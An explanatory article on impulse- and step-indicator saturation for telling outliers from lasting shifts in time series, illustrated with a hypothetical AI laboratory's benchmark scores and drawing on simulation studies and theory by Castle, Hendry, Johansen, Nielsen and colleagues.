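# Telling a one-off breakthrough from a lasting change: indicator saturation and surprising AI results

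## What separates an outlier from a lasting shift?

Indicator saturation is a family of statistical methods for finding outliers and lasting changes in a time series. An analyst gives every date its own candidate explanation and keeps the candidates that pass a statistical test. The methods come from econometrics, the branch of economics that fits statistical models to data. *Detecting Location Shifts During Model Selection by Step-indicator Saturation* (Castle, Doornik and colleagues, 2015) proposed the version that looks for lasting changes in level. Researchers have used the methods to study UK inflation and the cooling that follows large volcanic eruptions.

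The problem these methods address also comes up in artificial intelligence (AI), though nobody designed them for AI results. For example, a small, cheap AI model may score far higher on a test than earlier models of its size would suggest. Its developers then have to decide whether they have found something that will keep working or have had one good result.

### Trend, noise and significance

A time series is a set of observations in date order, such as a country's yearly unemployment rate or the scores of successive AI models on one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Many series have a trend, a persistent rise or fall over time, but observations seldom fall exactly on it. Noise is their ordinary scatter around the path that a statistical model predicts, and its standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures its size. If the noise follows the bell-shaped Normal distribution, about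 two thirds of observations fall within one σ of the path and about 95% within two.

To estimate the path from data, analysts usually fit a regression, an equation that explains one variable by others. The simplest has a single explanatory variable:

y_t = β₀ + β₁x_t + u_t

Here y_t is the observation at date t, x_t is the explanatory variable (for a trend, the date), β₀ is the level of y when x is zero, β₁ is the change in y that goes with a one-unit rise in x, and u_t is the noise. The usual method, least squares, picks the β₀ and β₁ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the observations and the line. The remaining gaps are the residuals.

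An estimate of β₁ would vary if the noise in the data were different, and its standard error measures how much it would typically vary. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic. In *Modelling our Changing World*, Castle and Hendry (2019) regress yearly UK inflation on money supply growth from 1877 to 2012. They get a slope of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.063, which gives a t-statistic of about 11.

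Whether a t-statistic counts as large depends on the significance level, which is the rate of false alarms the analyst will accept when there is nothing to find. At a level of 5% the t-statistic has to exceed about 2 in either direction, at 1% about 2.6, and at 0.1% about 3.35. Stricter levels matter when an analyst runs many tests. Castle and Hendry calculate that with 100 irrelevant candidates and a level of 1%, one will look significant on average, and the chance of no false alarms is only 0.37. At 0.1% that chance rises to 0.90. A laboratory that tracks a hundred benchmarks and notices only the most startling score runs the same risk of a false alarm, even if it does no formal testing.

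A statistically significant result can mislead in two ways. First, significance levels are accurate only if the noise behaves as the analyst assumed. When each shock permanently shifts a series, two unrelated series will look significantly related about 70% of the time in a test at the nominal 5% level. Second, a significant relation may be unstable. The relation in Castle and Hendry's inflation equation had a t-statistic of 11, but when they allowed the equation's level and slope to change at any date, they found seven changes in the level and five in the slope, and the standard deviation of the residuals fell from 4.1% to 1.9%.

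### Three readings of one surprising score

An *outlier* is an observation far from what the statistical model of the series predicts, after which the series returns to its old path. UK carbon dioxide emissions, for example, have some huge outliers in the 1920s. A *location shift* is a lasting change in the average level of a series, or in its level around a trend, such as the large fall in the UK birth rate after the introduction of oral contraception. A *slope change* is a lasting change in how fast a series grows, as when growth in UK output per head rose at intervals after the Industrial Revolution. "Regime change" can mean any lasting change in the process behind a series, but here it means a location shift or a slope change.

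All of these definitions refer to what happens afterwards. Whether an observation is an outlier depends partly on later observations, which do not exist yet when it arrives.

Suppose a laboratory records the benchmark score of each new small model it trains, where "small" means the model has few parameters (the numbers that training sets). The laboratory knows the trend in these scores, and the scores scatter around it with independent, Normal noise that has a standard deviation σ of 2 points. The next small model then scores 8 points above the trend, or 4σ.

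Under those assumptions, noise alone would produce a gap of 4σ or more in either direction about once in 16,000 scores, so the result easily passes even the 0.1% test. The laboratory can be fairly confident that something other than ordinary scatter caused the gap. But the test can't distinguish between the three kinds of change, because all three put this score at +8 and start to differ only at the next score.

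| Reading | This score | Next score | The one after | The one after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Location shift | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Slope change | +8 | +16 | +24 | +32 |

*Expected distance from the old trend, in points, if the whole 8 points come from the change.*

The uncertainty around these figures differs by case. If the surprise was an outlier, the next score should fall within about 4 points of the old trend 95% of the time, as before. If it was a location shift, the best single guess for the next score is +8, but the size of the shift is estimated from one noisy score, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. For a slope change it is about 4.5 points, because the effect of any error in the estimated slope doubles by the next date.

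The slope change in the table is large, with each new model gaining 8 points more than it would have under the old trend. If growth had picked up by only one point per model, scores would have taken eight models to reach 8 points above the old trend, and the scores just before the surprise would already have been above it. A sudden jump from a series that had been on its trend therefore fits a location shift or an outlier better than a slope change, though it does not rule out a slope change.

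Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) point out in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that a shift usually takes time to work through a system in which variables depend on their own past, so the data tend to show a smooth bend rather than the textbook step. An 8-point surprise might therefore be only part of a change that is still under way.

How remarkable a 4σ score is also depends on the assumption that the noise is Normal. Some distributions have fat tails, so they produce extreme values much more often than the Normal does, and a 4σ score is less remarkable in such a series. Castle and Hendry compare fat tails with a location shift. A fat-tailed process with an unchanged mean occasionally produces an isolated extreme value. In their example of a location shift, the mean of a Normal distribution moves by five standard deviations, after which most outcomes lie between three and seven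 standard deviations from the old mean. Anyone still using the old distribution would see one near-impossible event after another. Castle and Hendry argue that independent draws from an unchanged distribution could not produce that run, even with fat tails. A single extreme value is therefore compatible with either explanation, and it takes a run of them to indicate a shift.

### The two mistakes and what they cost

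Suppose the 8 points were a location shift and the laboratory treats them as an outlier. It keeps the old trend, and its next two forecasts are each about 8 points too low. Castle and colleagues show more generally that if the mean of a series moves from θ₀ to θ₀*, the average forecast error is θ₀* − θ₀ at every later date until the forecaster revises the estimate of the mean. This holds even if the forecaster had found the exact process that generated the data before the shift. They also show that if the mean of the series stays the same while every other coefficient in their equation changes, along with the means of the explanatory variables, the forecast errors become more spread out but still average zero. A missed slope change would produce larger errors than a missed location shift, growing from 16 to 24 to 32 points in the example.

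Castle and Hendry plot a series of forecasts of US output around the 2008 recession, each looking eight quarters ahead. The forecasts kept predicting a return to the old growth path while output was falling, and the errors persisted until near the bottom of the recession. Castle and Hendry attribute this to the way most forecasting equations include a long-run equilibrium and pull every forecast back towards it, even after the equilibrium has moved.

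The opposite mistake is to treat an outlier as a shift. If the laboratory raises its forecast to +8 and the next small model scores near the old trend, the forecast is about 8 points too high. The error recurs until the laboratory gives up the new level. Forecasters often use an intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast, in this case 8 points. If the following score is back on trend, there is no longer an error to add, so the correction disappears after one bad forecast.

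Castle and colleagues describe such adjustments as a form of insurance, in which the forecaster accepts more variable errors in normal times to avoid a long run of errors in one direction after a shift. In the example, a laboratory that always applied the correction would carry the noise in the last score into the next forecast. Even if nothing ever changed, the standard deviation of its errors would be 2.8 points instead of 2. Bad data make the forecasts less accurate still, because an error in the latest recorded value affects them in the same way as a shift at that date. If a marking error had inflated the small model's score, the correction would carry the whole error into the next forecast.

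Overlooking a shift harms forecasts more than overlooking an outlier. Castle and Hendry show this with two small artificial data sets, one containing an outlier and the other a location shift. Failing to model the outlier made the next forecast slightly worse and its margin of error somewhat wider. Failing to model the shift put the forecast close to the edge of the correct model's range and gave it a margin of error wider than the spread of all the earlier observations.

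Whether a laboratory should lean towards believing in a shift depends on what it would lose by being wrong. A research budget is harder to revise than a forecast. If the laboratory moves staff and computing time to whatever the small model did differently, and the score was an outlier, it may have spent months pursuing a level of performance that did not last. If it dismisses a real shift, it spends those months on a method that it could already have replaced. Which loss is larger depends on the project and can't be determined from the series of scores.

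A forecaster can also act on a surprise without accepting any explanation of it. Castle and Hendry found that a deliberately crude device, built to adapt quickly after a shift, forecast UK output between 2008 and 2012 much better than a conventional equation did. They add that this success is no reason to adopt the device as a model of the economy, least of all one for policy. Similarly, a laboratory could raise its forecast for the next small model without having good reason to think it knows why the last one did well.

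After one surprising result, should a laboratory, or an AI system that chooses which research to pursue, change its view of what works?

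## How does impulse-indicator saturation find outliers?

Impulse-indicator saturation (IIS) searches a record of past observations for outliers. An impulse indicator is a variable equal to 1 at one date and 0 at all others. IIS includes one such indicator for every observation among the model's candidate variables, so the analyst doesn't have to guess where the outliers are.

### More candidates than observations

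Suppose the laboratory has 40 scores, each measured as a distance from the trend. A model with an indicator for every score has 41 coefficients, one for each indicator and one for the average level, and least squares cannot estimate 41 coefficients from 40 observations. Leaving out one indicator makes the calculation possible but useless, because the model then fits every score exactly and leaves no residuals. The analyst needs residuals to estimate the noise, and needs that estimate to compute t-statistics.

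In a regression, the coefficient on an impulse indicator takes whatever value makes the model fit one particular observation exactly, so that observation no longer affects the other estimates. Adding the indicator is equivalent to deleting the observation and then measuring how far it lies from the prediction of a model fitted to the remaining data.

Hendry, Johansen and Santos (2007), in *Selecting a Regression Saturated by Indicators*, use this property in a procedure that enters the indicators one half at a time. For T observations, the first step is to estimate

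y_t = μ + δ₁d₁,t + δ₂d₂,t + … + δ_(T/2)d_(T/2),t + ε_t

Here d_j,t is the indicator for date j, δ_j is its coefficient, μ is the average level and ε_t is the noise. The estimates of μ and σ depend only on the second half of the observations, and the estimate of each δ_j is the distance of observation j from that estimated average. The analyst records the indicators that pass the significance test, removes all the first-half indicators, and repeats the step with those for the second half. Finally, the analyst enters the recorded indicators from both halves together and drops any that are no longer significant.

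Suppose the twelfth of the laboratory's 40 scores is 8 points above the trend and σ is 2 points, as before. In the first pass, scores 21 to 40 give an average near zero and an estimate of σ near 2. The indicator for the twelfth score has a coefficient of about 8 and a standard error of about 2.05, so its t-statistic is about 3.9. A 1% test on so few observations requires a t-statistic of at least about 2.9, so the analyst records the indicator.

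The second pass estimates the average and σ from scores 1 to 20, which include the outlier. The outlier raises the average by 0.4 points and the estimate of σ to about 2.6. Another outlier among the later scores would have to lie almost 8 points from the average to be detected, compared with about 6 points without the first outlier. An outlier in one half can therefore prevent the test from detecting one in the other.

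### Searching in blocks

Splitting the sample in half makes the method easy to analyse, but software tries more divisions. Castle and Hendry, in *Model Selection in Under-specified Equations Facing Breaks*, use Autometrics, a program that automates the choice of a regression model. It searches over blocks of candidates small enough to estimate, expanding and contracting the blocks as it goes. The *gets* package for the statistical language R selects indicators within each block, pools the ones it keeps and selects again from the pool. With several divisions, an outlier that inflates the noise estimate in one regression may have its own indicator in another, which stops it from inflating the estimate there. The search can choose among ordinary explanatory variables at the same time.

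Using more blocks did not noticeably increase false alarms in a test by Hendry and colleagues, even though it requires more regressions. They used artificial samples of 50 observations with no outliers and a 1% significance level. The search kept an average of between 0.490 and 0.496 indicators per sample, whether they used two blocks or six. In simulations by Castle, Doornik and Hendry, IIS could detect up to 20 shifts in 100 observations, which a search limited to one or two suspected dates could not do.

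Before accepting a model, Autometrics can also run diagnostic tests on it and backtrack if it fails. This sometimes keeps an irrelevant indicator in the model because a test would fail by chance without it. In Castle and Hendry's simulations with 100 observations, this option added between 0.1 and 0.2 indicators per sample on average.

### Gauge and potency

Two rates describe how well a search performs. Its *gauge* is the share of irrelevant indicators that it keeps, and its *potency* is the share of relevant indicators that it keeps. Johansen and Nielsen (2014), in *Outlier Detection Algorithms for Least Squares Time Series Regression*, define the gauge for outliers as the expected frequency of false detections.

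The gauge of IIS should be close to the significance level, α. If there are no outliers, a share α of observations will still be extreme enough by chance for their indicators to pass the test. A search over T indicators therefore keeps about αT of them, as would a search over any other T irrelevant candidates. Setting α to 1/T should produce about one false outlier whatever the length of the series, and each false outlier uses up roughly one observation.

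Hendry and Santos (2003), in *Regression Models with Data-based Indicator Variables*, tested how often the search keeps needless indicators. They generated a small sample of 40 observations from an equation with one explanatory variable and no outliers, added 25 needless indicators, and repeated this 10,000 times. At the 1% level, the search kept an average of 0.25 indicators, or 1% of the 25. The needless indicators did not bias the coefficient on the explanatory variable or affect its significance.

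The match is less exact in series that depend on their own past. In *Saturation in Autoregressive Models*, Santos and Hendry (2006) found a gauge of 5.3% to 5.4% at a nominal 5% level with 100 observations. The gauge rose to 5.8% when every shock had a permanent effect. At the 1% level, Castle and Hendry's searches with Autometrics kept about 1.4 or 1.5 indicators per 100 observations, compared with the one predicted by αT. These differences are small, but they show that αT is an approximation.

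The method's chance of detecting a real outlier, called its potency, depends mainly on how large the outlier is relative to the noise. Santos and Hendry placed one outlier in each artificial series of 100 observations and searched for it at the 2.5% significance level.

| Size of outlier | Share of searches that kept its indicator |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 41% |
| 2.5σ | 60% |
| 3σ | 77% |
| 4σ | 96% |

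Impulse-indicator saturation misses a 2σ outlier more often than not, so finding no outliers is weak evidence that a series contains no modest ones. These figures are also for a single outlier, with no others to inflate the noise estimate.

If the model predicts each observation partly from the one before, an outlier that doesn't feed into the later data, such as a marking error, also distorts the next prediction, so the next observation seems to deviate in the opposite direction. In the same experiments, when the dependence on the previous value was 0.9 and the outlier was 4σ, the search kept an indicator for that next date in 86% of samples. Two neighbouring impulses of opposite sign can therefore come from a single bad observation.

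### From food spending to robust statistics

IIS grew out of David Hendry's 1999 study of US food expenditure. His yearly data ran from 1931 to 1989 and included the Great Depression, the Second World War and the oil crises, which together made up a quarter of the sample. Hendry gave each observation in these episodes its own indicator, then condensed them into two terms. Hendry and Santos later examined the statistical properties of such indicators, partly to answer journal referees who distrusted them.

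Hendry and colleagues then worked out the theory for a complete set of indicators in the simplest possible model, a constant average plus noise. In *An analysis of the indicator saturation estimator as a robust regression estimator*, Johansen and Nielsen (2008) extended the theory to regressions with explanatory variables, trends and dependence on the past.

Johansen and Nielsen placed impulse-indicator saturation (IIS) within robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. One robust method, known as Huber's skip, fits a line by least squares but ignores every observation more than a set distance from it. This is hard to compute because the line depends on which observations are ignored, which in turn depends on the line. A one-step version starts from a preliminary line, drops the observations that lie too far from it, and fits the line again. Johansen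 and Nielsen showed that IIS is a method of this kind. IIS uses each half of the data to fit a preliminary line for judging the other half, then repeats the step from the combined result.

This gives analysts a formula for calculating valid standard errors for their estimates after the search. Johansen and Nielsen's results do not cover explanatory variables that grow exponentially, so a laboratory that wanted to explain scores by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would probably have to use the logarithm of compute.

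Johansen and Nielsen also compared the first round of IIS with a simpler procedure that fits the line to all the data, drops the observations with large residuals and refits. They found the two equally precise in large samples when the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time) and the halves are equal. Splitting the sample therefore loses no precision when there are no outliers. Any advantage must come from samples with outliers, for which they derived no results. The evidence for the potency of IIS comes from simulations and from calculations for simpler models.

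### What the search costs when nothing is wrong

Castle and Hendry estimate that an unnecessary search loses αT observations, which would make IIS 99% efficient at the 1% level. The formula that Hendry and colleagues derived for the simplest model gives a larger loss, with the variance of the estimated average about 8% higher at the 1% level than without a search. The loss is larger because IIS removes extreme observations rather than random ones, and it chooses them using noisy preliminary estimates. The standard error rises by only about 4%, which is still small.

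The search also makes the noise look smaller than it is, because it removes some of the largest residuals. Johansen and Nielsen's version corrects for this, but an analyst who uses the ordinary formula will underestimate σ and overstate every t-statistic in the final model.

| Significance level | False outliers per 100 observations | Increase in variance of the average | Underestimate of σ | Chance of finding one 4σ outlier |
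|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 22% | 13% | 98% |
| 1% | 1 | 8% | 4% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.6% | 76% |

*Large-sample approximations for Normal noise, calculated from the formulas of Hendry and colleagues and of Castle and Hendry. The first three columns of results assume that there are no outliers.*

Tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% removes most of the false detections and only slightly lowers the chance of finding a 4σ outlier. Tightening it further to 0.1% lowers that chance more, but may be worthwhile for a laboratory that tracks many series.

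### Is saturation just overfitting?

A model with as many candidate variables as observations might fit the noise. It would then look accurate on the data used to build it but perform badly on new data.

The final model contains only the indicators that pass the test, and the analyst controls how many irrelevant ones pass. Santos and Hendry take the average of αT as evidence that IIS does not overfit. Impulse indicators are also unusually easy to select. Santos, Hendry and Johansen point out in *Automatic selection of indicators in a fully saturated regression* that no two overlap, so one cannot stand in for another as correlated explanatory variables can. A false indicator removes one observation but does not create a spurious relationship between variables.

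Indicators can also help reveal a real relationship. Hendry and Santos generated samples of 200 observations in which some of the noise came from a distribution with very fat tails. Without indicators, a test detected the effect of the explanatory variable in 35% of samples. When they added an indicator for each residual larger than 2.5 standard deviations, detection rose to 56%. Some of that gain may be illusory, since removing large residuals also shrinks the estimated noise.

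The reply is convincing if the noise is roughly Normal and the significance level is strict. At 5%, a search of 100 clean observations produces five false outliers and underestimates σ by 13%. An analyst who then invented a story for each of the five would be overfitting in the ordinary sense, even though the software had worked as designed.

Fat tails are harder to deal with, because a stricter significance level reduces the number of false outliers but makes the stated error rate less accurate. Hendry and colleagues ran IIS on 300 observations from a fat-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) with no separate outliers. The search kept 15.6 indicators on average with a t-statistic cutoff of 2, and 8.1 with a cutoff of 2.5. They saw little sign of excess, because fat tails also inflate the estimate of σ, which lowers each observation's t-statistic. That is fair for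 the cutoff of 2, where Normal noise would give about 13.7 indicators. At 2.5, however, Normal noise would give only about 3.7, less than half the number the search kept. At the 0.1% level, about 1% of observations from this distribution would pass, ten times the nominal rate.

The usual checks on a model may miss the problem. An indicator makes the residual at its date exactly zero, and many zeros distort tests that use the residuals. Hendry and Santos examined a common test for noise whose size varies over the sample. With nine indicators in 50 observations, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 1% of samples, when it should have done so in 5%. They brought the rate much closer to 5% by leaving the indicators out of the test's own calculation. They also warn that a model with many indicators can pass a test for Normality even when the noise is not Normal.

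### Why a longer record barely helps

More data usually make a statistical test more powerful. The standard error of an average, for example, is σ/√T, so four times as many observations halve it. The test of a single impulse indicator doesn't improve in this way. In the simplest case, where the series is zero apart from noise and one outlier of size γ, Hendry and Santos show that the estimate of γ is

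γ̂ = γ + v

where v is the noise in that one observation. No other observation contains any information about γ, so the variance of the estimate stays at σ² however long the series grows.

If the laboratory also has to estimate the average level from its other scores, a longer record helps a little. With ten other scores, the standard error of an 8-point gap is 2√(1 + 1/10), or 2.10 points, and the t-statistic is 3.8. With a thousand, the standard error is 2.00 and the t-statistic is 4.0. A longer record gives better estimates of the trend and of σ, and a lower cutoff than a very short one, but the laboratory still can't use it to tell how much of the 8 points was noise. The same holds for an indicator on the latest observation. Hendry and Santos add that an impulse that isn't significant at once will never become significant unless someone revises the data.

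The test also depends on Normal noise more than most tests do. An average of many observations tends towards a Normal distribution even when the observations themselves are not Normal. The coefficient on an impulse indicator does not average out the noise at its date, so any fat tails in the noise carry over into the estimate.

An analyst can gain power by pooling several impulses. In a study of UK inflation since the nineteenth century, Hendry had 22 indicators left in his model. He sorted them into three groups, with effects of about 12%, 6% and 4%, and combined them into a single variable with a weight for each group. Hendry and Santos proved that the coefficient on such a variable can be estimated ever more precisely if outliers keep occurring and errors in the weights are unrelated to the weights. Pooling gives a better estimate of the typical effect of a group of events, but not of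 the effect of any single event.

### A lasting shift as a run of impulses

A simple search for outliers can miss a large location shift. Suppose the average of a series moves by 10σ halfway through. The overall average then lies about 5σ from a typical observation in either half. The shift inflates the estimated standard deviation to √(1 + 5²)σ, or about 5.1σ, so a typical observation is less than one estimated standard deviation from the average. A rule that flags anything more than two estimated standard deviations away will find nothing. Hendry and colleagues use a series like this to show how IIS can differ from ordinary outlier detection.

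Suppose the last eight of the laboratory's 40 scores are, apart from noise, 8 points above the old trend. If we estimate the average and σ from the later scores, the average is about 3.2 and σ is about 4.5, and the indicators for the early scores fail the test. If we estimate them from the early scores, the average is near zero and σ is near 2. The eight shifted scores then have t-statistics of about 3.9 on average, and six or seven of them would typically pass at the 1% level. The shift appears as a run of impulses with the same sign and similar sizes.

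When a series shifts to a new level, the search usually keeps a run of indicators with gaps in it. Santos and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations in which the level shifted for the last 20, and searched at the 2.5% significance level. The search kept 44% of the indicators in the shifted period for a 2σ shift, 74% (about 15 of the 20) for a 3σ shift, and 90% for a 4σ shift. Even a run with gaps is hard to attribute to chance. At the 1% significance level, with independent noise, two particular neighbouring observations would both be false outliers of the same sign in only about one in 20,000 samples.

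Hendry and colleagues recommend testing blocks of impulses for a common effect only among the indicators that the search has already kept. They warn that the many extra tests needed to check every possible pair, triplet or longer block would raise the false-alarm rate above α.

The choice of model can also hide a run. Hendry and colleagues consider a series whose mean shifts, and a model that needlessly includes the previous observation as an explanatory variable. Without indicators, the coefficient on that variable moves close to 1, so the model predicts that each observation will be close to the last and makes large errors only when the level changes. A shift that later reverses would leave two large residuals of opposite sign, which an analyst could easily mistake for two outliers. The model might still forecast well, but it would represent a single temporary change of level as a permanent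 dependence of each observation on the one before.

Even when the run is obvious, IIS describes it inefficiently. It uses eight coefficients, each estimated from a single score, for what may be one 8-point change. A step indicator, which equals 1 on one side of a date and 0 on the other, can describe the same change with one coefficient estimated from all eight scores. However, step indicators overlap, so they need their own analysis of gauge.

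## How does step-indicator saturation find lasting shifts?

Step-indicator saturation (SIS) adds a step indicator to the model for every date, so that the level can change at any of them. Each indicator equals 1 up to its date and 0 afterwards, and its coefficient measures how far the old level was above or below the new one. A lasting shift needs only one step, while a temporary shift within the record needs two, one for each end. An outlier also needs two, because it is a shift that lasts a single period. Some programs code the steps as 0 first and 1 afterwards, but Castle and colleagues found that this makes little difference to what a search detects.

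As with impulses, there are too many steps to estimate at once, so the simplest search enters half of them at a time. Unlike impulses, steps overlap, which makes the search harder. For example, the steps ending at dates 19 and 20 differ in only one observation.

### Why the first pass is weak

Suppose an analyst enters a step for every date in the first half of a record. The model then reproduces each of those observations exactly. Its level at any date is the sum of the coefficients on all the steps that are still equal to 1. Between date j and date j+1 only one step switches off, so the coefficient on that step has to equal the gap between the two observations:

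γ̂_j = y_j − y_(j+1)

If the series has an average of λ up to date T₁ and zero afterwards, the coefficient on the correct step is

γ̂_T₁ = λ + ε_T₁ − ε_(T₁+1)

The estimate uses only the two observations on either side of the change, however long the new level has lasted. It contains the noise from both, so its variance is 2σ², about twice that of an impulse indicator. The average t-statistic for a 4σ shift is therefore 4/√2, or about 2.8, instead of about 4. Castle and colleagues calculate that at the 1% level, a shift has to exceed about 3.8σ to have a 50% chance of passing at this stage.

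### How deleting weak steps restores power

The search can recover the lost information by deleting steps one at a time, starting with the least significant. Deleting the step between two dates forces them to share a level, which the model then estimates by averaging them. As more weak steps go, the stretches on either side of a surviving step grow longer, and its coefficient becomes the difference between two averages. If those stretches contain a and b observations, the variance of the coefficient is

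σ²(1/a + 1/b)

With one observation on each side, this is the 2σ² of the first pass. If the search deletes every step except the correct one, the stretches are the T₁ observations before the shift and the T − T₁ observations after it. The t-statistic then averages

√(T₁(T − T₁)/T) × λ/σ

In the laboratory's record of 40 scores, the last eight are 8 points (4σ) above the old trend. Deleting the other step indicators raises the average t-statistic for this shift from 2.8 to 10.1, which makes the test as strong as one by an analyst who knew the date of the shift in advance.

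| Observations averaged before and after the shift | Standard error of the shift | Average t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.8 points | 2.8 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.0 points | 4.0 |
| 8 and 8 | 1.0 point | 8.0 |
| 32 and 8 | 0.8 points | 10.1 |

*Calculated for an 8-point shift and noise of 2 points.*

Unlike an impulse, a step becomes easier to detect as observations accumulate at the new level, but the shorter of the two stretches, before or after the shift, limits the gain. Even with a thousand scores before the shift, eight scores after it would raise the average t-statistic only to about 11.3. With a single score after the shift, the step is no easier to detect than an impulse.

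Castle and colleagues think the search is unlikely to delete the correct step, because it first deletes the step with the smallest t-statistic, and that step seldom marks a real shift.

A search by halves has another weakness. If it finds a shift in the first half but leaves that step out when it searches the second half, it may select the nearest available step as a substitute. Doornik, Hendry and Pretis (2013), in *Step-indicator Saturation*, simulated this with a 4σ shift. When they left out the correct step, the search kept the first step of the second half in 92% of samples, compared with 3% when they carried the correct step forward. The final selection, which compares the steps from both halves, should remove the substitute. The multi-path search in Autometrics, which tries many blocks of steps and many orders of deletion, did about as well in the simulations without carrying steps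 forward.

### How often the search errs

Castle and colleagues tested SIS on artificial series of 100 observations, with 1,000 series for each experiment. When the series contained no shifts, a one-pass search kept 0.18% of the steps at the 0.1% significance level, 1.3% at the 1% level and 5.6% at the 5% level, so the gauge of SIS is slightly above the nominal rate. When the series contained real shifts, the multi-path search at the 1% level kept between 1.8% and 3.8% of the irrelevant steps. Some of the excess probably comes from steps placed a date or two away from a real shift, which count as irrelevant.

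The next table gives the potency for a single shift. A search counts as successful only if it keeps the step at exactly the right date.

| Method | 2σ shift | 4σ shift |
|---|---|---|
| Test at a date known in advance | 98–100% | 100% |
| One pass, no deletion | 12–16% | 59–63% |
| Search by halves, deleting one step at a time | 50–57% | 92–93% |
| Multi-path search | 55–58% | 92–95% |

*Simulations by Castle and colleagues at the 1% level, for shifts lasting 5 to 35 observations.*

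Deleting weak steps makes a large difference, especially for the smaller shift. The results were similar when the series contained a temporary shift, two temporary shifts in the same or opposite directions, or a shift that spanned the midpoint where the search splits the record. Adding ten relevant explanatory variables to the model did not noticeably lower potency.

### Errors in dating a shift

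The success rates in the table hardly rise with the length of the shift, even though the t-statistic formula implies that longer shifts are much easier to detect. This happens because many of the apparent misses are steps placed a few dates from the correct one. For a 2σ shift, Castle and colleagues counted how often the multi-path search kept a step near the correct date.

| Largest error allowed | Share of searches that found the shift |
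|---|---|
| Exact date | 55–59% |
| 1 date | 76–83% |
| 2 dates | 84–90% |
| 3 dates | 89–93% |

For a 4σ shift, the search almost always came within one date.

Even an analyst who knew both levels and the size of the noise would often pick the wrong date. With a 2σ shift, each level is only 1σ from the midpoint between them, so noise puts about one in six observations on the wrong side. In a long record, the best-fitting date would be exactly right about 64% of the time for a 2σ shift and about 95% for a 4σ shift. The multi-path search comes close to both limits.

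Dating errors matter if someone wants to know what caused a shift. Suppose the laboratory changed its training data for one model and its training method for the next, and the scores then rose by 2σ. The search would probably detect the rise but could easily link it to the wrong change. A higher t-statistic doesn't guarantee the right date, since in one of Castle and colleagues' artificial series, SIS chose a step that was two dates late and had a higher t-statistic than the step at the true date.

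### Impulses, curves and forward searches

Steps are better than impulses at describing lasting shifts but worse at describing outliers. Doornik and colleagues compared the two on a 2σ shift that lasted ten observations. On average, the retained impulses covered 25% of the shifted period, while the retained steps covered 98%. For a 4σ shift, the figures were 91% and 99%. For a single 4σ outlier, a search with impulses kept the right indicator in 91% of samples, while a search with steps kept each of the two steps it needed in 75%.

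A smooth curve can also look like a shift. Castle and colleagues constructed an explanatory variable that followed the path of a 4σ shift but had no effect on the series. Without step indicators, tests at the 1% level wrongly found the variable, its square or its cube significant in 73% to 87% of samples. With step indicators, the rate fell to 2% or 3%. When the curve was real and there was no shift, the search kept the three genuine terms somewhat less often with step indicators (56% to 63% of samples) than without them (67% or 68%). A laboratory that fits a curve to its scores without allowing for steps could mistake a sudden improvement for steady acceleration.

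Castle and colleagues also compared SIS with least angle regression, which starts with no variables and adds them one at a time, choosing whichever is most closely related to what the model has not yet explained. They used cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fitting, to decide when to stop. For single shifts lasting at least five observations, least angle regression kept the exact step in 80% to 85% of samples when the shift was 2σ and in 99% or more when it was 4σ, both higher than the rates for SIS.

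It also kept many more false steps. Its gauge was 1.7% with no shifts, 5% to 6% with one of these single shifts, and 16% to 17% with two temporary shifts, or about 16 false steps alongside four real ones. A single chosen date can be exactly right only about 64% of the time for a 2σ shift, so a success rate of 85% suggests that the method kept several neighbouring steps, which gave it more chances to include the right one.

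In simulations by Castle and colleagues, least angle regression, a forward search, kept more than 80% of the correct steps even with two temporary 2σ shifts. Yet they had argued that forward searches can miss multiple shifts, because no single step resembles a series that rises and falls more than once. Analysts cannot set least angle regression's rate of false steps in advance, but one who cared only about finding every shift might still prefer it.

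### A theory of false and missed steps

The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations. *Asymptotic Properties of the Gauge of Step-Indicator Saturation* (Nielsen and Qian, 2018) began a mathematical theory for large samples by analyzing false detections. *Asymptotic Properties of the Gauge and Power of Step-Indicator Saturation* (Nielsen and Qian, 2023) extended the theory to the chance of finding real shifts. *Econometric Theory* published a revised version under the same title (Nielsen and Qian, 2025).

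The theory covers a simplified, one-pass form of SIS. It estimates the average level and σ from one half of the record, then marks a shift in the other half wherever two neighbouring observations differ by at least √2 × σ̂ × c. Here σ̂ is the estimate of σ, and c is a cut-off the analyst chooses. If the noise is Normal, the difference between two observations is Normal too, so the ordinary cut-off applies, and a gauge of 1% requires c = 2.58. For the laboratory, where σ is 2 points, the rule would flag any two neighbouring scores that differed by about 7.3 points or more.

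Nielsen and Qian prove that, when there are no shifts, the share of false detections approaches the chosen gauge as the record grows. This holds whether the explanatory variables vary around a fixed average or wander without returning to one, and the analyst doesn't have to know which. The analyst does have to know the shape of the noise distribution. With fat-tailed noise, the Normal cut-off would keep too many false steps, just as it keeps too many false impulses.

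The number of false steps still varies from one record to another. Nielsen and Qian show that if an analyst raises the cut-off as the record lengthens, so that the expected number of false steps stays fixed, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. When the expected number is one, as it is for 100 observations at the 1% level, the chance of exactly one false step is 37% and the chance of two or more is 26%. A single step in such a record is therefore unremarkable unless its t-statistic is well above the cut-off. To keep the expected number at one in a record of 1,000 observations, the analyst must raise the cut-off to about 3.29.

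A loose gauge also distorts the rest of the model. Every false step starts a new segment with its own average level. At a gauge of 10%, a segment contains about ten observations, however long the record is. If the model predicts each observation partly from the previous one, estimating so many short-lived averages biases the estimate of that dependence. In simulations by Nielsen and Qian, the bias grew with the gauge and did not seem to shrink as the record lengthened, though they have not proved that it persists. The bias was about ten times smaller when the explanatory variable came from outside the series, and earlier theoretical work found no such bias for impulse indicators. Nielsen and Qian recommend a gauge of 1% for 100 observations and a fixed expected number of false steps for longer records.

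For a shift of δ standard deviations, the chance that the one-pass method detects it is approximately

Φ(−c + δ/√2) + Φ(−c − δ/√2)

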